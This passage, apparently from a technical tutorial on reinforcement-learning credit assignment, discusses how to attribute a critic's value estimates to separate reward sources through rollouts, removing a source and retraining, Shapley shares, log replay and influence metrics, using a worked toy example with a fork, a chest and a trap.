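*RREDCoT* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer et al., 2026) applies RUDDER's condition to a model's written reasoning. It divides the text into segments and uses the language model itself as the predictor. After each segment, it measures the probability the model assigns to the correct answer and to a reference solution. Segments that raise these probabilities receive more of the final reward. The method needs no extra generated text, whereas estimating the same values from rollouts would require many continuations of every segment.

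With a model of 4 billion parameters, the results were mostly better than with GRPO:

| Test | GRPO | RREDCoT |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 85.0% | 90.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 60.0% | 58.3% |
| AIME 2026 | 44.2% | 47.5% |
| Minerva | 91.5% | 93.5% |
| MATH-500 | 80.4% | 82.3% |

The differences on AIME 2025 and 2026 are small for a 30-question mathematics contest, and training took 1.5 to 2 times as much computation. The method usually needs a reference solution, and it can undervalue a segment that leads towards a different but equally valid one. Its credits measure progress towards an answer that the researchers supply, so they can differ from the changes in the policy's unaided success rate.

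Ielanskyi and colleagues also compared RREDCoT's credits with contribution analysis that doesn't use the correct answer. Leaving out one segment at a time gave results close to those from the network's gradients. RREDCoT's credits were more like the value changes measured by rollouts, particularly towards the end of the text. Analysing what influenced a model's output may therefore be a poor way to find out what earned the reward.

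Other methods also use differences between scores, but get the scores from other sources. *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (2026) describes one called RED, which scores each successively longer part of a response with a reward model (a network trained to rate responses) and credits each addition with the change in score. RED also produces spurious contributions if the reward model is unreliable on unfinished text.

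*ProbePO* (2026) estimates the expected reward at a few points inside a response by sampling continuations. In one example with three segments, the credits were +0.34, −0.41 and +0.72 with eight continuations per point, and +0.41, −0.10 and +0.53 with 32. The signs stayed the same, but the middle segment's negative credit shrank by about three quarters. Eight continuations per point may be enough to guide training over many responses, but they are too few to explain a single response.

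None of these three methods keeps different rewards apart. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) does so for models trained with several rewards at once. It gives each reward its own relevance score for every token and weights that reward's advantage by

w = (1 − β) + β × (token's relevance / average relevance)

With β = 0.5, a token with twice the average relevance gets a weight of 1.5 and an irrelevant token gets 0.5. The weights average 1 over a response, so the total credit for each reward doesn't change. The program then adds up the rewards for each token, but an investigator could save the separate figures first. These would show which parts of a finished response received credit for each reward, though not how much of each reward the critic had predicted while the model was writing.

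## Removing one reward source and recomputing or retraining

Rollouts, separate heads and return decomposition all divide a value that already exists. An investigator can also remove one reward source and measure how far the value falls. The result depends on what the investigator lets change after the removal. If the chest no longer gives a reward, the agent at the fork can keep walking left or learn to collect the coins, and the value falls by very different amounts in the two cases.

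Removing a source here means setting its reward to zero and leaving the rest of the environment unchanged. For example, the trap still ends the episode when its penalty is gone. Deleting the trap would change the game's rules as well as the reward.

### Four ways to remove the chest

If the critic has one head per source, the investigator can leave the chest head out of the sum. With the heads from the earlier example (1.00, 7.37, −0.37 and 0), the estimate for A falls from 8.0 to 0.63. The drop of 7.37 is the critic's estimate for the chest, including its overestimate. Subtracting the chest's contribution in the rollout table lowers the true value from 6.67 to 0.19.

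A critic with a single output has no head to leave out, so the investigator can instead freeze the policy and train a new critic on the same runs with the chest's rewards set to zero. An accurate new critic would give A a value of 0.19. Subtracting this from the old critic's 8.0 gives 7.81, which overstates the chest's contribution because it includes the old critic's entire error of 1.33. A fairer comparison is between two new critics trained on the same runs, one with the chest's rewards and one without.

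Even then, the new critics are reliable only for actions that the policy usually takes. In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) froze the policies of trained Atari agents and kept training copies of their action-value networks on data from those policies. When the training only evaluated the frozen policy, the networks fitted the data well but misjudged actions the policy rarely took. Agents that acted on these networks did far worse than the originals. At the fork, such a network could badly misjudge the value of going right even if its estimate for going left were accurate.

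The investigator can also replay the original training log from the beginning with the chest's rewards set to zero, as Irfan and colleagues did with the penalties in their driving study. The learner then goes through the same states and actions in the same order. Alternatively, the investigator can retrain the agent from scratch in an environment where the chest gives no reward, so that the policy, the critic and the experience can all change.

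| Operation | What stays the same | Value of A without the chest | What the result describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out the chest head | The critic's other heads | 0.63 | The existing critic |
| Train a new critic on the same runs | The policy | 0.19 | The policy in its environment |
| Replay the training log | The experience | Depends on the learning rule | What the learner took from that experience |
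| Retrain policy and critic | The environment and the training code | 5.42 | What an agent would learn without the chest |

### What the agent would do instead

With the policy fixed, removing a reward source lowers the true value by that source's component value, so the four drops add up to 6.67. Retraining changes the drop for the chest. Without the chest, going left would be worth only 0.19 and going right would be worth 5.42, so the retrained agent goes right and the value of A falls by 1.25.

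| Source removed | Drop, policy fixed | Choice after retraining | Drop after retraining | Drop after retraining, scored with all rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key | 1.00 | Left | 1.00 | 0 |
| Chest | 6.48 | Right | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Trap | −0.81 | Left | −0.81 | 0 |
| Coins | 0 | Left | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 6.67 | | 1.44 | 1.25 |

The drops after retraining add up to 1.44, so they can't serve as shares of the 6.67. The missing 5.23 is what the agent gains by changing its mind when the chest stops paying (5.42 − 0.19). In general, the old policy is still available after a removal, and it is worth V^π(s) − V_c(s). If retraining finds a policy π′ that is at least as good, then

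V^π(s) − V^{π′}_{−c}(s) ≤ V_c(s)

where V^{π′}_{−c}(s) is the value of the new policy without source c. The drop after retraining can be smaller than the component value, but not larger. This gives the investigator a useful check. If retraining without the chest lowered the value of A by more than 6.48, the new agent would have ended up with a worse policy than the one it could have copied. Either the training run failed or the missing reward had been helping the agent to learn, as the penalty for leaving the road probably did in the driving study.

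The last column of the table scores each retrained agent with the original rewards, including the one left out of its training. Removing the key or the trap penalty does not lower this score, because the agent still goes left. Most published studies are closer to this column because they score every agent on the same external measure, such as the share of tasks it completes.

Removing a reward component and retraining can raise a model's score as well as lower it. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter language model to use software tools, with a reward made of five components, then retrained it with each component set to zero in turn. Without the component for argument quality in tool calls, the score fell by 4.2 points on one benchmark and rose on another. The paper's explanation is that the model learned to make calls more aggressively once nothing penalised bad arguments.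 The changes in score therefore reflect this new behaviour as much as the removed reward.

### Removing several sources together

The chest and the coins are substitutes. Removing only the chest lowers the state's value by 1.25, and removing only the coins doesn't change it, because the other reward is still available. Removing both lowers the value by 6.48, since the best the agent can then do is go left for the key and risk the trap, which is worth 0.19. An investigator who only removes one source at a time would conclude that the coins don't matter.

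Substitution can also make a null result hard to interpret. In *Acrobotics* (2025), a study of four-legged robots on an obstacle course, one penalty discouraged changes in torque and a similar one discouraged changes in the chosen action. Retraining without the torque penalty made almost no difference. The paper suggests this is because the torque penalty's coefficient is a million times smaller than the other's. But the two penalties are in different units, so the coefficients alone don't prove this, and the other penalty may have had the same effect as the one removed. Removing both would help distinguish these explanations.

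*DPEPO* (2026) trains a language-model agent with one reward for trying different actions and another for reaching different states. Removing either reward clearly lowered performance, and removing both lowered it further.

Shapley values extend this idea to every possible set of sources. Let v(K) be the value of A after training with only the sources in the set K. The share of source c is

φ_c = Σ_K [|K|! (m − |K| − 1)! / m!] × [v(K ∪ {c}) − v(K)]

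where m is the number of sources and K runs over all sets that don't contain c. The factor in front is the probability that exactly the sources in K come before c in a random order. At the fork, the calculation needs all sixteen sets. With coins alone, for instance, v is 5.42, and with the trap alone it is 0, because the agent goes right to avoid the penalty.

| Source | Component value | Drop after retraining | Shapley share |
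|---|---|---|---|
| Key | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| Chest | 6.48 | 1.25 | 3.77 |
| Trap | −0.81 | −0.81 | −0.47 |
| Coins | 0 | 0 | 2.61 |
| Sum | 6.67 | 1.44 | 6.67 |

(The Shapley shares add up exactly before rounding.) The coins now have the second-largest share because they are worth a lot in any set without the chest, even though the trained agent never picks one up. The shares therefore describe how useful each source would be to a designer choosing which ones to include, but they poorly predict which rewards the agent will collect.

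*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) divides a state's expected return in this way among the state's features, such as an agent's position. It proves that no other division satisfies four fairness conditions at once, including that the shares add up to the total and that a feature which never changes anything gets zero. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023) points out that a prediction from no features is usually an average over the data, so the features' shares only account for the difference from that average. Reward sources are easier to handle in this respect, because the value with no reward sources is zero and their shares therefore account for the state's full value.

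With a fixed policy, Shapley averaging adds nothing, because removing the chest lowers the value by 6.48 whichever other sources are present. With retraining, it takes many training runs, because the number of sets doubles with every source. The nine reward terms in Lunar Lander would require 511 different training set-ups, each repeated with several random seeds. Removing each source alone, and then a few pairs that look like substitutes, is usually more practical.

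### Replaying the training log

Replay takes about as much computation as the original updates but needs no new experience. For simple critics, it also splits the learned estimate exactly, even if training stopped long before the critic was accurate.

Take a linear critic, V̂(s) = w·x(s), where x(s) is a list of numbers that describes the state and w is a list of learned weights. A table of values is the special case in which every state has a weight of its own. After step t, TD learning changes the weights by

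w_{t+1} = w_t + α_t (r_t + γ w_t·x_{t+1} − w_t·x_t) x_t

Collecting the terms that contain w_t gives

w_{t+1} = M_t w_t + α_t r_t x_t, with M_t = I − α_t x_t (x_t − γx_{t+1})ᵀ

The matrix M_t depends on the states in the log, the step size and the discount factor, but not on any reward. Applying the rule from the first step to the last, and starting from zero weights, we get

w_T = Σ_t (M_{T−1} ⋯ M_{t+1}) α_t r_t x_t

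Every reward in the log is multiplied by a factor that doesn't depend on the rewards. So if we write r_t as a sum over sources, the final weights are also a sum over sources, and each part is what a replay with only that source's rewards would produce. Nonzero initial weights add one more term, which is the same in every replay and so cancels when we compare replays with and without the chest.

Suppose a table starts at zero and learns from five runs along the left-hand path, with a step size of 0.5. The runs end in chest, chest, trap, chest and chest. After each run, the table contains these estimates for A:

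| After run | Key | Chest | Trap | Estimate for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.89 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 2.53 | 0 | 3.47 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 3.04 | −0.51 | 3.50 |

The chest gives its reward in the first run, but the reward doesn't affect A's value until the third, because each run moves value back by only one state. A replay without the chest's rewards ends with A at 0.46, which is lower than 3.50 by exactly the chest's 3.04. The component value of 6.48 would be wrong for this critic, which has learned less than half of it so far.

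Yau and colleagues proved a closely related result for tables of action values. For each action value, their agent also learns a belief map, a table of how often it expects to reach each state and action in the future, with later visits discounted. They showed by induction that if both tables start at zero, multiplying the expected visits by the rewards gives the learned action value after every update. If the reward depends only on the state and action, an investigator can therefore remove a reward source after training by changing the rewards in that multiplication, without replaying anything.

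### Where the exact split fails

Q-learning's target uses the value of the best next action, so a replay without the chest can either reuse the recorded choices of best action or choose again. Yau and colleagues update both tables using the action that the complete values favoured at the time. A replay that reuses those choices is still linear in the rewards, and it isolates the chest's share of the old estimate. With a long enough log, it gives A a value of 0.19 without the chest, since the recorded choice there is to go left. If the replay chooses again, going right is now better and A's value is 5.42, as long as the log contains enough visits to the coins. This is the value the learner could have learned from the same experience without the chest.

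In a neural network, no such replay is exact. The update multiplies the TD error by the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. That gradient depends on the current weights, which depend on every reward so far, so the chest's rewards affect how the network learns from the coins. Networks also start from random weights, which is why Yau and colleagues limit their guarantee to tables. Even a linear critic loses the exact split if its optimiser adjusts the step size to the size of recent gradients, as Adam does.

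A network retrained on recorded data can also fail for reasons unrelated to the removed reward. Ostrovski and colleagues trained pairs of action-value networks on the same batches in the same order. One network generated the data by playing the game, and the other only learned from it. The passive learner usually did much worse. After 100 million steps, the two networks preferred different actions in more than 75 percent of states, on average over 57 Atari games, although no reward had been removed. When half of the data came from the passive learner's own play, the performance gap disappeared.

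A sharp fall in performance after a replay without the chest could therefore result from passive learning. One control is to replay the unchanged log from several new sets of starting weights. If those agents also fail, removing the chest did not cause the fall. Replaying the unchanged log from the same starting weights would not work as a control, because it reproduces the original network exactly.

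Reward normalisation also breaks the split. Some training programs divide all rewards by a running measure of their spread. Removing a large source reduces the spread, which scales up the remaining rewards. GRPO, which works without a critic, subtracts the average reward of a group of runs and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose two runs in a group of four find the chest on the left, for 11 points each, and two collect the coins, for 6 each. The average is 8.5 and the standard deviation is 2.5, so the advantages are +1 and −1. Removing the key's 1 point leaves returns of 10 and 6, which give the same advantages, so the key's reward has no effect on this update, whatever its share of the return.

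Finally, replay cannot include experience that the agent would have collected without the source. Rege's general warning about this still applies, but the omission is sometimes small. For a learner with two options, Rege proves that the gap between replay and new data shrinks with the square of the learning rate, as long as the learner keeps trying both options. The gap is large when early changes persist in the weights, the agent's behaviour strongly affects its later data, and the possible futures differ a lot in value.

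In *RL-IF*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) estimated the same gap in simulated robots. They predicted the effect of removing training samples, once including the samples' influence on later data and once excluding it. Then they retrained with fresh data over two rounds to measure the real effects. On the four-legged Ant, the predictions had a rank correlation with the real effects of 0.192 with that influence included and 0.191 without it. On HalfCheetah, another simulated robot, both figures were 0.218.

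These results are reassuring for small changes, but removing a reward source affects every step where that source would have given reward, throughout training. At the fork, the difference between 0.19 and 5.42 comes entirely from changes in the agent's behavior. The correlations are also low in absolute terms, so neither version predicted the effects of removal very well.

### The influence metric

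Retraining for every source and every state would be far too slow for everyday debugging. The influence metric of MacGlashan and colleagues approximates its effect on the agent's choice of action from component heads alone. The ideal definition is the distance between two optimal actions:

I*_c(s) = ‖π*(s) − π*_{−c}(s)‖

where π* is the best policy for all the rewards and π*_{−c} is the best policy without source c. MacGlashan and colleagues define it for continuous actions and suggest a distance between probabilities for discrete ones.

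Their first approximation replaces full retraining with a single improvement step. It compares the action that maximises the total Q(s, a) with the action that maximises Q_{−c}(s, a), the total without component c. Both totals are for an agent that follows its old policy after this one action. This gives the right answer at A, where removing the chest changes the best action from left to right and removing any other source leaves it unchanged.

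The one-step method can make a wrong prediction one step before A. Suppose the agent can walk on to A or take 4 points and stop. Walking on is worth 0.9 × 6.67 = 6.00. Without the chest, the old policy would still turn left at A, so the one-step method values walking on at 0.17 and predicts that the agent would take the 4 points. A retrained agent would turn right at A and get 0.9 × 5.42 = 4.88, so it would still walk on. The chest therefore has a large one-step influence in this state but an ideal influence of zero.

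For continuous actions, MacGlashan and colleagues simplify further and compare the directions in which a small policy update would move the action:

I_c(s) = λ ‖∇_a Q(s, ā) − ∇_a Q_{−c}(s, ā)‖

Here ā is the policy's current action and λ is a step size. Researchers usually divide by the sum over all components to get a fraction.

*CycleRL* (2026), which trained a controller for a riderless bicycle, likely gives an example of a large value component with little influence on the trained controller's performance. The bicycle almost never falls, so the controller presumably receives the survival reward at nearly every step, and that reward's component could be large. But retraining without it barely changed the stability score, from 99.90 to 99.99 percent. Retraining without the reward for matching the target speed lowered the score to 96.71 percent and raised the average speed error from 0.18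 to 0.59 metres per second. According to *CycleRL*, the survival reward mainly makes training faster and steadier.

The gradient version can give two components equal influence even when one matters more. The two totals differ only by Q_c, so a component's influence is λ times the slope of its own value. At the best action, the slopes of all components sum to zero. If only two components depend on the action, their slopes are equal and opposite, so their influence is equal. Suppose one is −3(a − 1)² and the other is −a². The best action is 0.75, where the slopes are +1.5 and −1.5, and each component gets half of the influence. But removing the first component moves the best action to 0, and removing the second moves it to 1. The first shift is three times as large, which the one-step version would show.

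MacGlashan and colleagues use the metric to generate hypotheses. In Lunar Lander, the crash penalty was highly influential early in training and less so later, which suggests that the agent first learned not to crash. The shaping rewards for position, angle and speed remained influential to the end, which may mean that the agent relied on them too much. Several other terms never had much influence and may be unnecessary.

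Two of their three diagnostic cases, the landing reward that the critic could not anticipate and the crash penalty with the wrong sign, rely on the component predictions rather than on influence. The third involves partial removal. In Bipedal Walker Hardcore, a two-legged robot has to cross rough ground, and an untrained robot falls far more often than it makes progress. Early in training, the penalty for falling had much more influence than the reward for moving forward, the predicted forward reward was close to zero, and many robots stood still.

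MacGlashan and colleagues guessed that the penalty was discouraging exploration. To test this, they reduced its initial weight to 0.01 and raised it towards 1 during training. Over ten trials, the robots made significantly more forward progress in the first 200,000 training steps. This is the most convincing of their influence results because they intervened on the penalty.

A reward can strongly affect an agent without being useful. *LocusRL* (2026) trained language-model agents for competitive games and reversed the sign of a frequent rule-based reward, keeping the starting weights and the reward for winning the same. After 100 steps, the reversal had severely harmed the agent in all three seeds. Yet agents trained with the correct sign did no better than agents trained only on the final result.

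### Designing a retraining study

Two runs of the same training program can produce quite different agents, so the difference between one run with a reward source and one without it may be due to chance. *Around the World* (2026), a robotics study with one run per design, says that its comparisons don't measure this variability.

Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, publish results for each seed. They trained a language model of 0.8 billion parameters to answer questions with a search tool. One version of the reward paid only for an exactly correct answer. Another gave partial credit for overlapping words. The remaining version also paid 0.1 for a well-formed answer that would otherwise have scored zero. The model learned with GRPO, so the study has no critic and says nothing about value estimates, but it does show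 how much retraining results can vary. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers after at most 180 training steps, against 9.2 percent before training:

| Reward | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial credit and 0.1 for format | 32.2 | 29.2 | 30.8 | 30.7 |
| Partial credit | 31.3 | 28.3 | 31.8 | 30.5 |
| Exact answers only | 30.1 | 26.4 | 24.9 | 27.1 |

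Removing the format reward lowered the score by 0.9 points with two seeds, including seed 42, and raised it by 1.0 points with seed 44. Even the direction of the effect is therefore unclear, and an experiment with only one seed could have led to either conclusion.

Removing partial credit lowered the score with every seed. Jayadas and colleagues calculate that a given reward would come last three times in a row by chance with probability (1/3)³, or about 0.037. This is correct if they had chosen that reward in advance; otherwise the probability is 0.11. The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. Compared with partial credit alone, the losses were 1.2, 1.9 and 6.9 points. An ordinary 95 percent interval for their mean runs from a gain of 4.4 points to a loss of 11.1. If other seeds varied as much, reducing the standard error to one point would take about ten seeds.

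Each altered run should share a seed with a control run, so that both have the same starting weights, data order and random numbers. Jayadas and colleagues matched the data order and sampling within each seed. Matching removes only some of the noise, because the two runs will drift apart once their policies differ. Repeating a few controls with the same seed also helps, because parallel hardware can give different results from identical settings.

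All runs should stop at the same point. When Jayadas and colleagues let seed 44 continue to about 310 steps, the run rewarded for exact answers reached 31.8 percent and overtook the version with the format reward, at 30.9. The model may simply learn more slowly from the sparse reward. They also chose each run's best checkpoint using the same questions on which they reported results, which inflates every score. Choosing checkpoints on a separate set of questions would avoid this.

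The number of runs depends on the number of comparisons. If a removal had no effect, each matched pair would be equally likely to favour either side, and eight pairs would all favour the same side with probability 2/2⁸, or 0.008. That is low enough to allow for five comparisons at the usual 5 percent level. At the fork, these would be the four single removals and the joint removal of chest and coins. Adding the control makes six set-ups of eight runs each, or 48 runs. A full run cost Jayadas and colleagues $120 to $140, so the study would cost roughly $5,800 to $6,700.

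The investigator must also check that the retrained agents kept exploring. Suppose an agent trained without the chest settles on the left-hand path before trying the right. The value of A then falls by 6.48, as it would under a fixed policy, and the result would suggest that the chest has no substitute. To rule this out, the investigator should log how often each agent reached the coins during training. If an agent rarely did, the investigator can start some training episodes on the right-hand path and see whether the agent learns to prefer it.

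Larger tasks need more general measures than a count of visits. *DPEPO* tracked how often its agents repeated actions and state changes, how varied their exploration was and how long their runs lasted. Without the exploration rewards, the agents repeated themselves more. Jayadas and colleagues monitored the randomness of the model's choices and the size of its updates. When the model was rewarded only for exact answers, its updates were the smallest for every seed, and none of the runs diverged. They concluded that the signal was too weak, not that training had become unstable.

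Removing reward terms can make training collapse. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a report on training a language model to use tools, describes a run that dropped all the auxiliary terms and kept only the reward for the answer. The model began to call its tools excessively, and the run ended early, at about step 600. The report also lists removals of single terms, but marks some of those runs as unfinished and draws only tentative conclusions from them. A collapsed run is good evidence that the auxiliary terms as a group kept training stable, but it can't be used to calculate how much reward each one contributed, because the agent's score after a collapse depends mostly on when someone stopped the run.

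## Checking whether the result describes the critic

At the fork, the component values add up to 6.67, but the critic's estimate is 8.0. Rollouts can't explain the extra 1.33, because they measure only the rewards the agent receives. TD errors show where along the path the excess arises. To find out which rewards the estimate depends on, the investigator has to alter a state and read the unchanged critic's estimate for it.

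### Where the residual arises

Let δ_t be the TD error at step t of a run that starts in s. If we discount the TD errors and add them up, almost all the estimates cancel:

Σ_t γ^t δ_t = Σ_t γ^t r_t + Σ_t [γ^{t+1} V̂(s_{t+1}) − γ^t V̂(s_t)] = G − V̂(s)

Every estimate after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the estimate after the end of the episode is zero. Averaging over runs turns G into V^π(s), so

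V̂(s) − V^π(s) = −E[Σ_t γ^t δ_t]

The residual is the negative of the expected discounted sum of the TD errors from s onwards. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) proves the same relation for action values in terms of the Bellman error, which is the average TD error with the opposite sign.

Suppose the critic's estimates are 8.0 at A, 7.2 in the corridor and 8.0 in the chest room. The average TD error at A is 1 + 0.9 × 7.2 − 8.0 = −0.52. In the corridor it is 0.9 × 8.0 − 7.2 = 0, and in the chest room it is 7 − 8.0 = −1.

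| State | Estimate | True value | Average TD error | Discount | Part of the residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8.0 | 6.67 | −0.52 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| Corridor | 7.2 | 6.30 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Chest room | 8.0 | 7.00 | −1.00 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Total | | | | | 1.33 |

The corridor's estimate is 0.9 too high, but it adds nothing to the residual because it only passes on the chest room's error. The 0.52 at A is a mismatch between neighbouring estimates, since the key and the corridor together account for only 7.48 of the 8.0 estimated there. A different critic could have the same estimate at A but different errors elsewhere. If it estimated 7.78 in the corridor and 8.64 in the chest room, the whole residual of 1.33 would arise in the chest room.

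The two parts need very different numbers of runs. The first step from A always gives the key and leads to the corridor, so one run is enough to establish the 0.52. In the chest room, the TD error is +2 with the chest and −13 with the trap. Its standard deviation after discounting is 4.86, the same as for the total return, so a standard error of 0.1 again takes about 2,362 runs. Starting these runs in the chest room shortens each one from three steps to one.

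Checking that the TD errors are small can't replace checking the sum, because Fujimoto and colleagues show that TD errors can be small when the value estimates are far off. If every estimate in an endless task is too high by 100 and γ = 0.99, the errors in neighbouring estimates nearly cancel and the average TD error is only −1. Estimates that are randomly 1 too high or 1 too low produce TD errors of about the same size. In their experiments, value functions trained to minimise the Bellman error directly reached the lowest Bellman error but were further from the true values than functions trained by a standard iterative method. This happened even with a million transitions from the policy they were evaluating.

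Incomplete data can hide the error completely. If a log stops in the corridor, and the corridor's estimate is 7.78, the only TD error in the log is zero, although the estimate for A is 1.33 too high. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that if a dataset omits a step that the policy can reach, infinitely many wrong value functions fit the rest with no error. The investigator therefore needs complete new runs of the current policy. The TD errors in an old training log cannot replace these runs, because both the policy and the critic have changed since.

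### Equal totals from different rewards

The chest room's estimate of 8.0 is 1 too high, but that does not determine what the critic has learned wrongly. At least three explanations fit:

| What the critic has learned about the room | Chest | Trap | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chest appears 86.7 percent of the time | 8.67 | −0.67 | 8.00 |
| The chest pays 11.25 | 9.00 | −1.00 | 8.00 |
| The trap carries no penalty | 8.00 | 0 | 8.00 |

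TD errors depend on the estimate and the rewards received, which are the same in all three rows, so they can't distinguish between these explanations.

For the same reason, a residual of zero does not prove that the shares are right. Suppose a critic has learned that the chest appears 70 percent of the time and that the trap carries no penalty. Its estimate for the chest room is 0.7 × 10 = 7, which is correct. If its estimates for the corridor and A are also correct, the average TD error is zero in every state on the path. Yet the critic undervalues the chest and leaves out the trap's penalty, and no number of rollouts would reveal either mistake.

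Yau and colleagues argue formally that a value does not determine the future behind it. In their example, an agent first goes up or down, then makes a second choice that earns 2 or 1 on either branch, with no discounting. An agent that chooses well earns 2 on either branch, so the starting state has a value of 2 whichever branch the agent takes, and nobody can infer the branch from that value. Nor can one learn to predict an agent's future from earlier agents with similar values, since even agents with identical values may take different routes.

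Yau and colleagues conclude that explanations of this kind can't be recovered after training, but their example doesn't support so strong a conclusion. Their proof relies on a tie between two optimal policies. Without a tie, an investigator who has accurate action values and the rules of the game can follow the best action from state to state and see which rewards lie ahead. Even with a tie, running the agent shows which branch it takes. The three explanations of the chest room are a more serious obstacle. They arise whenever the critic may have learned something false, even without a tie, and watching every run doesn't rule any of them out.

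### Recorded expectations and real outcomes

Yau and colleagues solve this by recording the information during training, in belief maps of expected future visits that their agents learn alongside the action values. In a taxi game, the maps for the best and second-best actions showed two different but equally good routes, so ties like those in the proof do occur in practice.

Yau and colleagues' blackjack comparison shows how a recorded expectation can differ from what happens. The player holds 7, the dealer shows 5, and the player draws a card. For each of two agents, the researchers plotted the hands that followed in forward simulation beside those in the agent's belief map. The overcautious agent had learned from a small set of stored games, and its map gave too much weight to going bust. A hand of 7 can't exceed 21 with one more card, so the exaggerated risk must come from later draws.

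A belief map can differ from the rollouts without being wrong. In cartpole, where an agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the map spread over many more states than the simulation reached. The simulation is deterministic, so every rerun from the same state was identical. But the agent's input grouped all positions and speeds into only 162 combinations, and one combination can lead to many different futures. Yau and colleagues think this explains the difference. This is another reason to average rollouts over details missing from the critic's input.

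### How far critics depart from rollouts

Kazemnejad and colleagues compared a PPO critic's estimates with rollouts for a 7-billion-parameter language model solving mathematics problems. At each step of an answer, they estimated the success rate from 256 continuations and compared it with the critic's output. The share of the critic's outputs within 0.05 of the estimated success rate started low and rose to about 65 percent during training.

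They also sampled five possible next steps from the same point and checked whether the critic gave the best one the highest value. For most of training, it did so little more than 20 percent of the time, the rate expected from guessing. Averaging nine continuations identified the best step far more reliably, so the steps did differ in value.

A critic can look well trained by a standard measure without distinguishing one step from another. The measure is explained variance, the share of the variation in returns that the critic's estimates account for, and for this critic it was between 0.7 and 0.9. Suppose half the problems are easy, with a success rate of 0.95, and half are hard, with a success rate of 0.05. The returns have a variance of 0.25 overall but only 0.0475 within each group. A critic that gave every state of an easy problem 0.95 and every state of a hard one 0.05 would have an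 explained variance of 1 − 0.0475/0.25 = 0.81.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, tested whether a critic's estimate moves in the right direction as an answer gets longer. When the model wrongly claimed in one answer that an equation had only one solution, its success rate in rollouts fell by 0.992, but the critic's estimate rose by 0.036. To see how common such mismatches were, they measured the success rate at nine points in each of eight answers to each of 64 problems, using 128 continuations per point. The critic's estimate changed in the same direction as the success rate 50.34 percent of the time near the start of training and 45.91 percent of the time at the last checkpoint.

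Some disagreement comes from noise in the reference. At a success rate of 0.5, an average of 128 continuations has a standard error of 0.044, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of 0.0625. If the true success rate rose by 0.03, the measured change would have the right sign only about 68 percent of the time, so even a perfect critic would appear wrong in about a third of cases. Such small changes are common, since Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most steps in an answer barely affect the chance of success.

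Wang and colleagues therefore repeated their main comparisons using only changes larger than one standard error. This filter is fairly weak, since an interval with no true change would still pass about a third of the time, unless the success rate is close to 0 or 1. It also selects different parts of the answers at each checkpoint. The share of the PPO critic's intervals that passed fell from 40 percent to 33 percent during training, so the decline in accuracy may partly reflect a change in which intervals were tested.

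Noise in the reference can't explain an accuracy below 50 percent if its errors are unrelated to the critic's, because such errors only pull the result towards 50. The last checkpoint had between 1,300 and 2,000 usable intervals, depending on the filter. Treating them as independent gives a standard error of 1.1 to 1.4 points, although they are not quite independent because neighbouring intervals share a measurement. The critic may be slightly worse than guessing, but the safer conclusion is that the direction of its changes carries almost no information.

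A changing policy doesn't explain the low accuracy either. When Wang and colleagues froze the policy and trained a standard critic on it, the critic got the direction right 50.51 percent of the time, with a 95 percent interval from 49.15 to 51.79. Their own critic, which outputs a change at every token and sums them to get the log-odds of success, reached 52.71 percent in the same test. Using it in training raised average mathematics scores by 7.0 and 8.4 points for two models, so a critic can be much more useful for training and still give the wrong direction almost half the time.

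Estimates can be close to the true values even when their changes are wrong, because a change between two steps is often smaller than the error at each of them:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Critic's estimate | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.58 |

No estimate here is off by more than 0.05, but the critic gets the direction of both changes wrong. Measurements in *Hista and Numca* show that a low average error proves little. Giving every state of a problem the same value, the average reward of 40 answers, produced an average error of 0.164. A PPO critic's error was 0.161 on data it had not seen and 0.152 on data it had trained on. The constant value is almost as accurate as the critic, even though it doesn't depend on what the model has written and so contains no information about individual steps.

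Larger critics may not solve the problem. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (*Bringing Value Models Back*, 2026) trained critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict the values of one fixed policy, using ten random seeds for each size. The average error hardly changed with size but varied sharply between seeds. They argue that some value functions need more computation than a network can do in a single pass, and they got better results from a critic that writes out its reasoning before giving a score. The variation between seeds matters most for an investigator, because an explanation of one critic may not hold for another from the same training program. Any test therefore has to use the critic being explained.

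### Comparing many states

A single state gives one equation for several unknown shares. With many states, an investigator can check whether the critic's estimate rises and falls with each component. This means measuring the component values with rollouts in, say, 200 states and fitting

V̂(s) ≈ b₀ + Σ_c b_c V_c(s)

If the critic is accurate, every slope b_c is 1 and b₀ is 0. A trap slope near zero would support the explanation that the critic ignores the trap.

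Noise in the rollouts makes the slopes too small. With 100 rollouts per state, the estimated chest component has a standard error of 0.32. If its true value varies between states with a standard deviation of 1, and no other component varies, an accurate critic would get a slope of about 1/(1 + 0.32²) = 0.91. An investigator who expected exactly 1 would wrongly conclude that the critic had an error.

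A more basic problem is that components often vary together. Suppose the states differ only in p, the probability of finding the chest. Measured from A, the chest component is 8.1p and the trap component is −4.05(1 − p). Each is a linear function of the other, so no amount of data can separate their slopes. The coin and the end wall in CoinRun's training levels had the same problem until Langosco and colleagues moved the coin.

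### Removing a source and reading the unchanged critic

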